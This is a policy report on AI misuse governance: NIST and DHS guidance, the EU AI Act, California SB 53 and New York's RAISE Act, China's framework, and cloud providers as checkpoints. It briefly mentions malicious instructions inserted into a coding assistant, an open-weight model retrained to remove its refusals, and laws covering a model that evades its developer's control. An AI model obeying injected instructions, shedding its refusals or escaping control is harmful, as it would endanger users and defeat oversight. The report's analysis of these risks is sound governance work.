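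This could seem a reason to give developers fewer duties, and an invented example partly supports that view. Suppose an attack on a water utility has four steps: entering the office network, finding a route to the control equipment, logging in, and causing damage. If each has a 50% chance of success, the whole attack succeeds 6.25% of the time. A model that raises the chance of finding the route to 90% increases this to 11.25%. If the utility then improves its logins so that only 5% of attempts get through, the AI-assisted attack succeeds about 1.1% of the time. Taking the model away instead would only have lowered the rate to 6.25%. The Monterrey attack also stalled at the login.

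The comparison changes when an attacker targets 1,000 utilities. With the model's help, about 112 attacks succeed. A safeguard that denied the attacker this help would prevent 50 of them, whereas nearly 500 utilities would have to improve their logins to prevent as many. A developer's safeguard therefore protects many utilities even when it affects only one step of the attack, unless the attacker can switch to an equally good open-weight model.

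The argument that a model is a minor element is also stronger for biological weapons than for cyberattacks. Building a biological weapon involves physical work that software cannot do. Almost every step of a cyberattack takes place on a computer, and the institute warns that attackers could expand automated operations without more people. A developer whose model can carry out the whole attack would have little basis for making this argument.

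A harder problem is that, if risk depends on the whole chain, a developer has to estimate things it can seldom see: how many attackers there are, what they want, what tools they have and how well their targets can defend themselves. The institute concedes that developers may lack the expertise to assess some risks and may be unable to simulate an attacker's resources. Under the institute's own criterion of insight and control, developers should test and restrict their models, but government agencies and defenders should supply much of the information about attackers and targets. The draft allows for this cooperation but doesn't make anyone responsible for starting it.

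### What became of the draft

NIST released the second draft on 15 January 2025. Five days later, President Trump revoked the executive order that gave the institute its definition of a dual-use foundation model and part of its mandate. The draft kept some legal basis because it also cited the National AI Initiative Act, which a president cannot revoke. NIST continued to accept comments until 15 March.

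The Institute for Security and Technology's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a letter dated 14 March, was one of the late responses. It includes material from four of the think tank's reports. One is about reducing malicious use at each stage of an AI system's life, and two are about why organisations fail to comply with rules, which is an important subject for voluntary guidance.

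In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, re-established the AI Safety Institute as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Its name changed again in 2026, when Trump ordered agencies to call AI "super intelligence", and it is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. *We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself* (Dinner, 2026) reports on the order at NASA.

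The centre still works on misuse. According to NIST's web page on its mandate, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre's tasks include making voluntary agreements with developers and testing for "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". They also include opposing "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments.

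The draft seems not to have advanced since early 2025. In early December 2026, NIST's list of the centre's news included the second draft but no final version or notice of withdrawal. However, ExecutiveGov reported that a later NIST plan for AI security controls named "Draft NIST AI 800-1" among the documents it would draw on.

NIST has published other documents in the same series. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST invited comments until March 2026 on AI 800-2, a draft about testing language models. AI 800-3 covers the statistics of such tests, and AI 800-4 covers monitoring models after release. According to gHale's *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (2026), NIST and CISA released ten voluntary practices in October 2026 for handling incidents that occur during the training and testing of AI agents.

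NIST's draft *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) is the closest successor to the work on marginal risk. It covers how to measure "uplift", the extra ability that a model gives its user. NIST opened the draft for comment on 24 November 2026, with a deadline of 22 February 2027. Good measurements would help a developer replace the guesses in the cyber appendix's calculation with evidence.

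Responsibility for the centre may also be shifting. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (October 2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. The newer documents concentrate on testing, monitoring and incidents during development, and none clearly replaces the section on the eight groups. A hosting platform or app store seeking NIST's advice on its role in preventing misuse would still have to use the January 2025 draft.

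## Laws that place misuse duties on developers

The NIST and DHS guidance is voluntary, but the European Union, California and New York have passed laws that require developers of the most advanced models to do some of what it recommends. All three laws identify these developers mainly by how much computing power they use to train their models. The laws place few or no duties on cloud hosts and have no category for attackers.

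### Providers and deployers in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act classifies organisations by their role in bringing a product to market or using it. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines a provider as one that develops an AI system or general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that took effect in July 2026, left both definitions unchanged, as Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows.

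This makes "deployer" a broader term than in the MIT survey, where an organisation that relies on an AI product without changing it much is a user. Under the Act, a hospital becomes a deployer when its staff use an X-ray tool. In the Claude Code case, Anthropic was the provider of both the model and the coding agent. According to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*, the Commission's AI Office is now solely responsible for supervising systems whose provider also made the underlying model. The AI Office would therefore oversee both products.

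The Act's definitions don't clearly cover attackers. A gang that runs extortion as a business might count as a deployer, while someone who wanted to make a pathogen for personal reasons might fall under the exemption for private use. Criminal law deals with both, so their classification under the Act matters little. The Act's term "reasonably foreseeable misuse" covers any foreseeable use outside a system's intended purpose, including honest mistakes.

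The duties most relevant to catastrophic misuse fall on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a risk of large-scale harm that is specific to the most capable models and can spread through the supply chain. The Act presumes such a risk if training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps), according to guidelines from the European Commission (2025). The Commission can also designate other models. A provider can contest the presumption with evidence about its model's capabilities, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025).

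These providers have four extra duties. They must test their models, including by having people try to defeat the safeguards. They must assess and reduce systemic risks, including those that come from how people use the model (Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)* reproduces the wording). They must report serious incidents, and they must protect the model and its physical infrastructure from attack.

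A single death is enough to count as a serious incident. Disruption to critical infrastructure counts only if it is "serious and irreversible". If a hospital diverted ambulances for two hours and then recovered, the incident would probably not count unless the delay seriously harmed a patient.

The Act leaves the details to a voluntary code. Under *Article 55*, providers may rely on such a code to demonstrate compliance until the EU publishes a harmonised standard. The *Code of Practice* (2025) names four systemic risks that its signatories must assess:

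- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks
- help with large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers
- loss of human control over AI

The risks from weapons and cyberattacks mainly involve misuse, and the risks from manipulation can too. For the first two, signatories consider whether a model lowers the barriers for attackers or increases the damage they can do. Signatories assess these risks before release and manage them throughout the model's life, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. A company that does not sign must show by other means that it meets the four duties.

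### Cloud companies and affected people under the Act

The EU AI Act defines an "operator" as a provider, product manufacturer, deployer, authorised representative, importer or distributor. A company that only rents out processors is none of these, and the Act does not require it to check what customers train or run on its machines. It may still have to share technical information with a customer that makes high-risk AI systems, and other EU law requires large cloud companies to secure their own networks.

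A cloud company can still take on duties through a contract. The Act requires a developer to secure the computers it rents, so the developer will need the cloud company to guard the data centre. This protects the model from theft but doesn't address criminals who rent servers directly.

A platform that offers other companies' models is harder to classify. The Act defines a distributor as someone who makes an AI *system* available, so, read literally, it does not count a platform that offers only models as a distributor. The DHS framework would class the same platform as a developer.

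The Act also applies to "affected persons" in the EU, though it does not define them. They can complain to a national authority if they think a company has broken the Act. Someone subject to a significant decision based on certain high-risk systems can also ask the deployer to explain it. This would help the rejected loan applicant whom one MIT panellist described. A patient whose records a criminal stole has no such decision to ask about, and a complaint would help only if a company had broken the Act. The patient would have to rely on another law to get compensation.

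### What California and New York require

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reports that the governor had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and a rewritten version in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The rewritten Act closely follows SB 53 and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

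The table compares the text of SB 53 in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) with the amending bill published by the New York State Senate (2026).

| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Same |
| Large frontier developer | Also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, including affiliates | Same |
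| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Deadline if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Who receives ordinary reports | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Maximum civil penalty for large developers | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

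Under both laws, every frontier developer must publish basic information about each new model, such as its intended uses and any restrictions. It must also report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A large developer must also publish and follow a safety framework that explains how it tests for dangerous capabilities, decides on safeguards, uses outside assessors and protects unreleased models from theft. It must summarise its risk assessments when it releases a model, and regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of risks from its internal use of models.

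Both states let each company choose its own thresholds and safeguards, and neither sets a level of safety that a model must reach. The state can penalise a company for breaking its published commitments, so a company with a vague framework may find compliance easier than one that made precise promises.

The penalties can also be small compared with the cost of a safeguard. In the earlier moral hazard example, the safeguard cost $50 million. A company that promised it and then skipped it would risk a California penalty of $1 million per violation. The EU can fine a provider of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of $10 billion could be fined up to $300 million, so the safeguard would be cheaper if the company expected to be caught. Lawsuits and lost customers could add to the cost of skipping it in either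 place.

Only the state attorneys general can seek civil penalties for broken safety duties, and only from large developers. New York's law states that it creates no right for private individuals to sue over violations. It also lets a large developer argue that someone else, such as a criminal who misused its model, was responsible for a harm.

### Which kinds of misuse the state laws cover

Both states define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does at least one of three things:

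- gives expert-level help to create or release a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or acts that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human committed them, "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision"
- evades the control of its developer or user

The condition about human oversight excludes much of what this field calls cyber misuse. The definition covers the risk of a person using a model to help make a biological weapon. But if a person uses a model to break into a power company and supervises the attack, the risk seems to fall outside the definition, even if the damage exceeds $1 billion. A human attacker was in charge in both the Claude Code extortion and the Monterrey intrusion. A court might decide, however, that an attacker who only picks a target and waits is not meaningfully supervising.

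The definition also lets developers disregard the risk from information only if similar information is publicly available from a source other than a foundation model. A company therefore cannot excuse its model's answers by pointing to a rival's model that gives the same ones. This helps address harm that builds up over many releases, which NIST's marginal risk calculation can miss. However, the rule covers only information and does not settle how to count a model that automates work.

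The duty to report is narrower still. The theft of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. In cases of misuse, a developer has to report only after a catastrophic risk has led to harm. A developer that caught someone planning a biological attack and closed the account might have nothing to report under these laws. Reports go to public authorities, and the laws, like the DHS and NIST guidance, give developers no clear duty to warn the intended victim.

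### Why the laws count computing power and revenue

Lawmakers need a test that a company can apply before it knows what its model can do. Computing power can serve as that test because developers plan it before training starts, and models trained with more of it have generally been more capable. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year, with its first recommendations due by 1 January 2027. The department must consider whether developers can tell in advance if the law covers them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result.

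California's legislature set the $500 million revenue threshold to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. A company with that much revenue can afford to hire assessors. In the MIT survey's terms, revenue roughly measures a company's capability to address a risk, while computing power roughly measures how much its model could contribute to the harm.

Both measures can miss dangerous models. The EU's computing threshold is a tenth of the states', so a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations is presumed to have systemic risk in Europe but is not a frontier model in California. Better training methods will let more dangerous models fall below the thresholds. If these methods cut the computing power needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, a developer could match a model at California's threshold with about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations after two years, and with less than the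 EU threshold after three.

A start-up with $2 billion from investors and $100 million in revenue could train a model above the threshold without becoming a "large" developer. It would have to publish basic information and report incidents, but it would not need a safety framework or face the civil penalties.

California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may in the future pose significant catastrophic risk and require new legislation. The European Commission similarly accepts that some models below its threshold may pose systemic risks, for example because of their reach or the software built around them. The Commission can designate such a model as posing systemic risk, but neither state law gives officials that power.

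None of the three sets of frontier rules covers specialised biology models that lack general abilities, however useful those models might be to someone making a weapon.

People who modify open-weight models mostly fall outside these duties too. California counts retraining towards a model's total computing power, but a developer qualifies as a frontier developer only if it has itself used, or intends to use, enough computing power to pass the threshold. The volunteer in the NIST example, who retrains a model to remove its refusals, used very little. Under the European Commission guidelines, someone who modifies a model generally becomes its provider only if the changes use more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, a third is 10²⁵, and removing refusals takes a tiny fraction of that.

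There are good reasons to leave the volunteer out. A hobbyist could not carry out a serious assessment of catastrophic risk, and regulators could not supervise thousands of hobbyists. The original developer also decides whether to release the model's parameters. But the thresholds cover only the companies that lawmakers thought could reasonably carry the duties, so an assessor should not treat the thresholds as a list of everyone who can make a model dangerous.

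### How large a catastrophe has to be

New York's original Act defined "critical harm" as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage, according to TechRepublic's *RAISE Act*. It covered only models whose computing costs exceeded $100 million, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains. The rewritten Act uses California's tests for both the harm and the models covered.

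The MIT survey's definition of a catastrophe is far more demanding.

| Definition | People | Money | Survey threshold divided by this one |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, and New York as amended | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries | More than $1 billion | 20,000 for people, 100 for money |
| New York's original "critical harm" | At least 100 deaths or serious injuries | At least $1 billion | 10,000 for people, 100 for money |
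| MIT survey, "catastrophic" | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | 1 |

The casualty thresholds differ by more than the ratios show, because the state laws count serious injuries as well as deaths, while the survey's threshold counts only deaths. On the survey's scale, an attack that killed 51 people would be "substantial", two levels below a catastrophe, and a loss of just over $1 billion would be "severe", one level below.

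The survey's estimate of a 21% chance of catastrophe from weapons and cyberattacks therefore can't be used as the probability of an event covered by SB 53. The law's lower thresholds alone would make a covered event more likely, but its definition is narrower in other ways. It requires a single incident, a frontier model and one of the three kinds of conduct. Thousands of small ransom attacks could add up to a catastrophe in the survey, but not under the state laws. A poison made with a frontier model's help could kill 60 people and meet California's definition, but fall far short of the survey's.

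Company reports have the same problem. A developer could truthfully report a low "catastrophic risk" under SB 53 even if its model were very useful to criminals who supervise their own cyberattacks. Anyone comparing such a report with the survey or the EU's systemic risks needs to check which events each one includes.

### Who is covered across 1,000 governance documents

These three laws are a small part of what governments have written about AI. *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (Mylius, Slattery and colleagues, 2025) sorts more than 950 documents by the risks, sectors and actors they cover. The team, from MIT and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), used CSET's AGORA collection of AI laws, policies and proposals.

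According to CSET, the researchers compared five language models with six human reviewers on six documents, then chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 to classify the rest. Six documents are a small test for such a varied collection, because a model that reads statutes well might misread a strategy paper or a standard.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map* divides the actors in each document into four roles. Proposers draft the rules, targets must comply with them, enforcers oversee compliance, and monitors track whether the rules work. In SB 53, for example, the California legislature is the proposer, frontier developers are the targets, the attorney general is the enforcer, and the Office of Emergency Services does much of the monitoring. These roles are more informative than the MIT survey's single category of governance actors.

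Readers can filter the map's chart of actors by features such as jurisdiction and legislative status. The map mostly reflects the United States because it draws largely on American government documents in English, most of them federal. The enforcers it shows are therefore likely to be mainly federal bodies, whereas the European Commission and two state attorneys general enforce the three laws described here. Public administration was the most covered sector, which suggests that many of the documents concern the government's own use of AI rather than private developers.

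The most covered risks were governance failure, attacks on AI systems and lack of transparency. Weapons and cyberattacks ranked below the top three but above the bottom three. The researchers found that the language model's coverage scores tended to be too high when a document used governance-related language. This could have inflated the score for governance failure in particular, since nearly every law mentions oversight or compliance.

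The accommodation, food and other services sector was among the least covered, and the MIT panel also rated it low for vulnerability. One binding law can protect a sector more than dozens of proposals, so the number of documents covering a sector does not measure how well it is protected.

### China's division by life-cycle stage

The first version of China's *AI Safety Governance Framework* (v1.0) had separate guidelines for developers, service providers and users. TC260, a standards committee under the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet and AI regulator, published it in 2024.

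Version 2.0, released in September 2025, replaced those guidelines with advice for each stage of an AI system's life, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. The new version keeps the older division as a general principle. Science and Technology Daily's *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management* (2025) reports that it still stresses clear security responsibilities for developers, service providers and users.

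The new guidelines contain more than 30 measures across four stages. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* gives examples, and the roles below are those that would usually carry them out.

| Stage | Example | Usual role |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development | Keep a way to return to an earlier version | Developer |
| Deployment | Check outside tools for security flaws | Service provider |
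| Operation | Keep logs and watermark AI-generated content | Service provider |
| Use | Avoid entering sensitive data or relying on AI too much | User |

Dividing duties by stage suits organisations that do several jobs. A company that retrains an open-weight model and offers it to the public would look at the advice for development, deployment and operation, without having to decide whether it was a "developer". But several companies may take part in one stage, and each could leave a task to the others. A hospital that uses no AI takes part in none of the stages, so it is left out here, as it is from the EU's list of operators.

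Version 2.0 gives misuse more attention than its predecessor did. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, report that the new version warns that terrorists could use AI to learn about weapons, and recommends excluding sensitive material on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles from training data. It also warns that open-source models make it easier for criminals to train malicious ones. Sheehan and Singer find the proposed remedy unsatisfying because it only involves better assessing how security flaws spread from one model to another. That would not stop a criminal from retraining a model that has no such flaws.

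The framework is not binding, and control of political content has driven most of China's binding AI rules so far. But Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn its guidance into binding standards much faster than the United States does. Ten days after the framework's release, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a standard for grading AI risks. The framework bases these grades on a system's level of intelligence, its purpose and the scale of its use, so a widely used model could receive a high grade even if its developer trained it with relatively little computing power.

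## Cloud and compute providers as targets and as checkpoints

The frameworks differ more about cloud providers than about any other actor. The MIT survey grouped them with suppliers of training data, DHS asked them to watch for unusual activity, NIST's draft mainly called for them to guard their customers' models, and the EU and state laws gave them almost no duties of their own. None of the frameworks calls for a provider to identify its customers, who may include a developer training a frontier model, a bank processing payments and a criminal renting a server.

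*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues that compute providers should serve as checkpoints. It defines a compute provider as an entity that owns and operates data centres, including a company such as Meta that mainly uses its own. The definition excludes companies that only supply data or only offer access to a ready-made model. Anthropic is therefore not a compute provider when it sells access to Claude, but Amazon is one when it rents machines to Anthropic.

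### Four functions for compute providers

Heim and colleagues think compute providers would make good intermediaries between governments and AI developers. Few companies own enough chips to train a frontier model, each usually serves several developers, and any can cut off a customer's access. Governments already use banks in a similar way, by requiring them to identify customers, keep records and block illegal payments. Heim and colleagues propose four functions for compute providers: securing, keeping records, verifying and enforcing.

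Securing means guarding buildings, hardware and networks so that nobody can steal a model or shut down the services that depend on it. Customers remain responsible for their own staff, passwords and software. Heim and colleagues judged in 2024 that a careful customer of a careful provider was probably safe from most opportunistic criminals, but almost certainly not from state-backed hackers.

Keeping records means storing information about who customers are and how much computing power they use. Providers already do much of this for billing. If an attack involved a rented cluster (a group of linked machines), investigators could use the records to trace the renter.

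Verifying takes more effort because the provider has to check who the customer is and whether the customer's activity matches what it declared. For example, a developer might say it is training several small models when its use of the machines looks more like one large training run. Enforcing means limiting or cutting off access when a customer breaks the provider's terms or a regulator orders it.

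Heim and colleagues treat verifying and enforcing as separate roles for cloud providers. A provider might close an account after a police tip without checking anything itself, or report a suspicious customer and leave the decision to a regulator. A law could therefore require cloud companies to check customers without making them decide what those customers may do.

These functions are weaker when the provider and the developer are the same company. Google trains its models in its own data centres, so it would be checking itself. Close partners, such as Microsoft and OpenAI, also share an interest in rapid progress and might collude on false reports. Heim and colleagues suggest whistleblower schemes and direct inspections for such cases. Without these measures, the checks would be least reliable for some of the companies with the most capable models.

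### What a provider can see

Heim and colleagues interviewed six commercial compute providers and examined the privacy policies of large and small ones. The table summarises what they found.

| Information | Do providers collect it? | What it can show | How a customer could hide it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name, payment details, internet address | Yes | Who is renting | Give false details |
| Number of chips and hours of use | Yes | The most computing the customer could have done | Very difficult |
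| Power use and traffic between machines | Yes | Whether the work looks like training or everyday use of a model | Change the pattern, and lose efficiency |
| Activity inside each machine | Some do | A closer estimate of the computing done | Change the pattern, and lose efficiency |
| Code, data and models | No | What the work is for | No need, since providers normally cannot look |

The billing records are enough for a rough upper limit on a customer's computing:

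total operations = chips × peak speed × share of peak speed used × time

A customer would need about 38,000 chips running for 90 days to reach the 10²⁶ operations specified in the California and New York laws. This assumes that each chip can do about 10¹⁵ operations per second, roughly the speed of an Nvidia H100, and that the customer gets 34% of that speed. Heim and colleagues estimate around 60,000 chips for the same period and percentage. On either figure, very few customers rent enough chips to need a close look.

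Working out what those customers are doing is harder. Heim and colleagues describe an experiment in which software told apart AI workloads of ten different designs with 95% accuracy. But researchers had mostly run the workloads themselves on a few types of hardware, and real customers' workloads would vary more. Even a 5% error rate could be too high. Suppose a provider checked 10,000 workloads, ten of which were training runs that customers should have reported. If the software wrongly flagged 5% of the others, it would produce about 500 false alarms while catching nine or ten real cases.

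A customer could also split a training run between several providers so that none of them saw the whole. Heim and colleagues think this would be difficult, because each new generation of models tends to need about ten times as much computing as the last. Training a model with 10²⁷ operations would take more than ten providers to keep each share below the 10²⁶ threshold. That argument is weaker near the threshold, since two providers would be enough for a model that needed 1.5 × 10²⁶. Providers could catch this by sharing information, but they would have to avoid exposing trade secrets or breaking competition law.

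Compute providers cannot see what their customers' work is for, which is the biggest gap in their ability to catch misuse. A model that answers customers' questions and a model that writes malware may use chips in much the same way. Telling them apart would require access to the customer's code or data, which Heim and colleagues consider unacceptable as a routine check.

They see more promise in "confidential computing", in which a protected area of a chip keeps code and data secret even from the machine's owner. A customer could use it to prove one fact, such as that it had run a particular safety test, without revealing anything else. In 2024 nobody had fully tested this approach in commercial use. It would also stop a provider from inspecting a customer's code and data when it had good reason to suspect a crime, so a regulator would need to decide in advance which facts customers must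 prove.

### The customer-identity rule proposed in 2024

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed making some of these checks compulsory. The proposal, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), first describes a problem older than today's AI models, in which foreign hackers rent American servers, use them to spy or to attack critical infrastructure, and then quickly move to new ones. Some rent through foreign resellers that may not know who the user is. The bureau noted that this also makes it harder for the government to identify victims and help them defend themselves. Better customer records could therefore help the government warn the target of an attack.

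The proposed rule would require US companies that rent out basic computing power to verify the identity of every foreign customer with an account, however small. They would also have to make their foreign resellers carry out the same checks. Separately, they would have to report to the department any deal they knew could let a foreign customer train a large AI model with potential uses in cyberattacks. Heim and colleagues put the threshold for these reports at 10²⁶ operations.

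According to *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements*, a summary by the law firm Fenwick, providers would collect customers' names, addresses, payment details, email addresses, telephone numbers and internet addresses. They would also have to identify anyone who owned at least 25% of a customer or had substantial control over it. A provider that could not verify a customer would have to take a further step, such as monitoring the account more closely or closing it.

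The commerce secretary could also restrict accounts for a foreign person with a pattern of malicious use, or for people in a country where many customers or resellers were involved in such use. Providers with a good programme for deterring abuse could apply for an exemption from the identity checks.

Many of the objections date from a 2021 consultation, which drew 21 comments. Some respondents said experienced attackers would get around the checks. Others worried about the cost, European privacy law, and foreign customers moving to non-American companies. The i2Coalition (2024), a trade group for internet infrastructure companies, later told the department that the 2024 version had "fatal flaws". The group expected that version to harm a wide range of companies, users who value their privacy and, ultimately, national security.

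Heim and colleagues concentrated on the few customers using enough computing power for frontier AI, and did not defend the checks on every foreign account. This answers much of the objection about evasion. A criminal who needs one server can pay with a stolen card and a false name, but it is hard to spend about $160 million anonymously, which is what 38,000 chips would cost for 90 days at an assumed price of $2 per chip per hour. Heim and colleagues also thought the proposal was too narrow because it ignored American customers, who could train a dangerous model just as easily.

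AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* lists the rule as proposed but not enacted, and the department does not appear to have finalised it since. The rule's requirement to report AI training came from President Biden's 2023 order, since revoked, but its customer identity checks came from a separate order that President Trump signed on 19 January 2021. So the department could probably still introduce the identity checks without the reporting requirement.

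### The cluster duties in SB 1047

California's SB 1047 would have covered American customers too. The bill defined a computing cluster as a set of machines with fast connections between them and a theoretical maximum speed of at least 10²⁰ operations per second. Biden's order required owners of clusters that met nearly the same definition to report them to the government.

The duties applied when a customer used enough computing power to train a model covered by the bill, which at first meant more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million. The operator of the cluster would have had to:

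- record the customer's identity, contact details, means of payment and business purpose
- assess whether the customer intended to train a covered model
- check the information again before each further use on that scale
- log the internet addresses and times of access
- keep records of its compliance for seven years and show them to the attorney general on request
- be able to shut down promptly any machines the customer was using to train or run models

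This list covers record keeping, verification and enforcement, three of Heim and colleagues' functions. The last duty, shutdown, was the most demanding. A federal identity rule might help investigators identify suspects after an attack, but a shutdown could stop a model while it was causing harm. It could also cut off a hospital or a bank that relied on the same model, so an operator would need to know when to use it as well as how.

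The definition of a cluster excluded some that were large enough to train a covered model. At 10¹⁵ operations per second for each chip, a cluster would need 100,000 chips to reach 10²⁰. The 38,000 chips in the earlier example could train a covered model in three months, yet their owner would have had no duties. Heim and colleagues similarly argued that the reporting threshold in Biden's order was too high to include every cluster capable of training frontier AI.

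Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected mainly to the bill's overall approach rather than its duties on cluster operators. He argued that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. SB 53, which he signed a year later, dropped those duties.

### New rules aimed at China

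Since then, US policy has concentrated on Chinese access to American chips. *The Invisible Backbone*, an August 2026 report by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, mentions that Shenzhen University, which has links to the Chinese state, accessed advanced Nvidia chips through Amazon's cloud. Export controls restricted the sale of such chips to China but did not stop Chinese customers from renting them elsewhere.

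In June 2026, US Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced the Cloud Security Act to address this. The bill would let cloud companies report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries to the Commerce Department, according to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (IANS, 2026). Because reporting would be voluntary, the bill would place a much lighter burden on providers than the 2024 proposal.

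A binding rule followed, taking effect on 19 November (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule is meant to stop customers from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions. Suppliers need a licence to provide advanced chips for a data centre that offers "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The rule also added licence requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) notes that this means much closer scrutiny of sales to data centres run by third parties.

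Data centre operators that want these chips will now need to know who owns their customers, so the rule indirectly introduces a kind of identity check. But it selects customers by nationality and scale, not by what they do. An extortion gang in a country without an arms embargo would go unnoticed, while an ordinary Chinese software company might attract attention. The rule may slow a rival state's AI programme, but it would do little about the criminals in most of the cases that worry people in this field.

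### What customer checks miss

Even perfect customer checks would miss an attacker who downloads an open-weight model and runs it on a few machines. Eight rented chips running for 30 days at the same 34% of peak speed would perform about 7 × 10²¹ operations, about 1/14,000 of the 10²⁶ threshold. If the attacker owns the machines, no cloud company is involved.

Lowering the threshold would not solve this. A rule that included eight chips would cover thousands of universities and small companies, and the provider still could not see what they were doing. An attacker could also avoid renting chips by using a commercial coding agent, as the extortionist who used Claude Code did, and then only the agent's developer could see the individual user.

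Heim and colleagues accept much of this, saying that their scheme would work best against risks from large-scale training and deployment and that other measures should complement it. A check could still apply to the company that trained the open-weight model, and a regulator could require safety tests before release. Neither would apply if the company trained the model in a country without such a scheme. Heim and colleagues expect strict rules in one country to push some high-risk projects to other countries, so they consider international agreement essential.

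Customer checks have some value against smaller attackers too. Many intruders, whether or not they use AI, rent ordinary servers to hide where an attack comes from, and this was the original reason for the 2024 proposal. An attacker who wants to run thousands of copies of a model at once will need far more than eight chips. Customer checks are most useful against large projects and least useful against a small group with a capable model that anyone can download.

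### Shared software, power and networks

The case for using cloud companies as checkpoints depends on there being few of them. That concentration also makes them attractive targets, because one successful attack can affect many customers. *Securing cloud infrastructure for AI* (2026), by the US think tank the Atlantic Council, adds that the problem can be greater than the number of companies suggests. Cloud services that different firms built independently can have similar security flaws because they use the same open-source software or similar designs.

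Its main example is a flaw in an Nvidia toolkit for running AI programs in containers, which separate programs on the same machine. In July 2025, researchers at the security company Wiz reported that the flaw let an attacker break out of a container. It affected customers whichever cloud company they used, so switching provider would not have protected them.

The Atlantic Council found that no system exists for checking whether a flaw in one cloud is also in the others. Cloud companies do not fully disclose flaws they can fix without their customers' help. Microsoft and Google promised in 2024 to publish the critical ones, but each company decides what counts as critical. A flaw without a public identifier cannot appear in CISA's list of flaws that attackers are known to have used. In early 2025, the US government dissolved its Cyber Safety Review Board, which had investigated a major breach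 at Microsoft.

The think tank also worries that newer cloud companies specialising in AI may have less security experience. AI chips are scarce, and a developer that needs them quickly may accept weaker protection. The concern is plausible, but the report does not compare the security records of new and established companies.

According to ARI, the large transformers and specialised substations that supply data centres often have little protection, and losing one could take a data centre offline for months. Most AI data centres have only short-term backup power. Their internet traffic passes through a few exchange points, and fibre cables often follow the same routes as power lines, so one accident or attack could cut both.

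ARI cites AI's use in fraud detection, electricity grids, government offices and military planning to show how far other sectors depend on it. In a 2024 survey, 64% of US federal employees said they used AI at least several times a week. This is better evidence of use than of dependence. An official can work for a day without a writing assistant, but a bank cannot carry on without the servers behind its payment system. ARI's argument would be stronger if it showed which services would stop and how soon.

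In July 2025 an attacker inserted malicious instructions into the official version of Amazon Q Developer, a coding assistant with 964,000 installations. A syntax error stopped the instructions from running. If they had run, most of the damage would have fallen on the people who had installed the assistant rather than on Amazon, its supplier.

Designating AI as a critical infrastructure sector, as ARI recommends, would give cloud companies and developers a formal way to share warnings with the government. The designation alone would not require them to reveal shared flaws, which is the Atlantic Council's main concern.

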